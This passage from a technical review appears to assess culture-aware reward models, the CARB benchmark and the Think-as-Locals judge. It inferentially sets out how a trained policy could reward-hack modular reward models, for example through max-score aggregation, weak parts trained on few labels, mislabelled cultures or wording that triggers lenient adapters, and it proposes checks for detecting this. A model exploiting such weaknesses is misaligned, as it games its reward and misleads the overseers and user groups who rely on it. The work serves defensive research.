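In an experiment with policies trained using 17 reward models, CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with under 10% for M-RewardBench. One reward model that scored only 31% on M-RewardBench accounts for much of this gap. Without it, M-RewardBench would explain about 35% of the variation on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

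The paper also describes one training run as reward hacking, but the reward in that run fell after about 100 steps in both training and validation. A policy that exploits its reward model should get a rising training reward, so this run looks more like failed training.

### Writing the criteria first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals as a remedy for reliance on surface cues. A generative judge writes weighted criteria for the question, then compares two answers against them and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning gives the judge +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a term for how much its written reasoning raised the probability of the correct verdict.

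Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the reported average score on CARB and M-RewardBench rose from 73.5% to 83.2%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points or about 13% in relative terms. The tests covered Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. When the researchers repeated the experiment with altered answers, the trained judge also responded more to cultural content and less to surface changes.

Most of the gain on CARB probably comes from the training data, since about 45% of the training pairs were left over from building CARB. The published version of RM-R1, an earlier reasoning judge, scored 54.6% on CARB, and retraining it on the new data raised its score to 75.5%. Think-as-Locals scored 78.8% at the same size, so the method may have added about three points.

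Written criteria also don't supply missing knowledge. In the paper's example, the judge must decide whether guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. Its criteria are accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%). These would suit a question about any country, so the verdict still depends on what the backbone has learned about Chinese guests. The tests also used fixed answers, so they don't show whether a policy in training could learn to exploit the judge.

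### Where modular designs are easiest to exploit

The experiments above measured faults in general reward models and judges. Nobody seems to have trained a policy on a reward model with culture-specific parts and then asked members of those cultures whether its answers had got worse. The weaknesses described here are therefore inferences.

If the composite score is the maximum across the culture-specific parts, a policy needs a high score from only one of them. Suppose ten groups would all score each of 16 answers at 1, but every estimated score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the composite is the mean, the top answer will score about 1.28. If it is the maximum, the top answer will score about 2.33, although it is no better than the rest. If all ten parts make the same errors, averaging doesn't reduce them, and the top answer will score about 1.88 under either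 rule.

A policy can most easily exploit errors in the parts trained on few labels. For a simple head with independent labels, the standard error of the weights is about seven times as large with 20 labels as with 1,000. The risk is greater under the minimum or adaptive weighting, which can give a small group's part more influence.

A wrong culture label can produce a misleading score even when the adapter, head or expert it selects works perfectly. If the system labels a Portuguese user as Brazilian, the policy can earn a high score for an answer that suits Brazilians. The other components won't reveal the error, because only the selected one scores the answer. If a router reads the answer as well as the user's profile, the policy could also learn wording that activates lenient adapters.

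### Checks during and after training

A developer can keep one reward model out of policy training and check whether its scores rise with the training reward. This model should have a different backbone and, if possible, different labels. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a separate language model with no access to the preference labels detected more reward hacking than the large reward model trained on those labels did. A growing gap between the two scores is a warning, but a small gap is weak evidence of safety, as the mathematics experiment with four model families shows.

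Fresh ratings from the group are better evidence. Members who did not supply training labels can make blind comparisons of the policy's answers with the original model's, early in training and again at the end. If the reward rises while the policy's win rate falls, the policy is exploiting the reward. With 200 independent comparisons at each stage, a fall from 65% to 55% would be about two standard errors, just large enough to notice. Guo and colleagues found native ratings more useful than larger sets of generic preferences for training language models in cultural awareness.

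A formal guarantee would take far more data. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much quality can be lost by selecting high-scoring answers. They use two independent measures of quality so that noise in one is not mistaken for shared error. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs, which is more than a small community could collect.

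Developers should also report results separately for each group, as Oh and colleagues do for their country reward models, because an average can hide one group's loss. They can include simple statistics, such as answer length, the share of answers with lists and the share in the user's own language. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared faults by comparing such statistics with the preference data. If the same change appears in every group's answers but not in the answers that group's members preferred, the shared backbone is the likely source.
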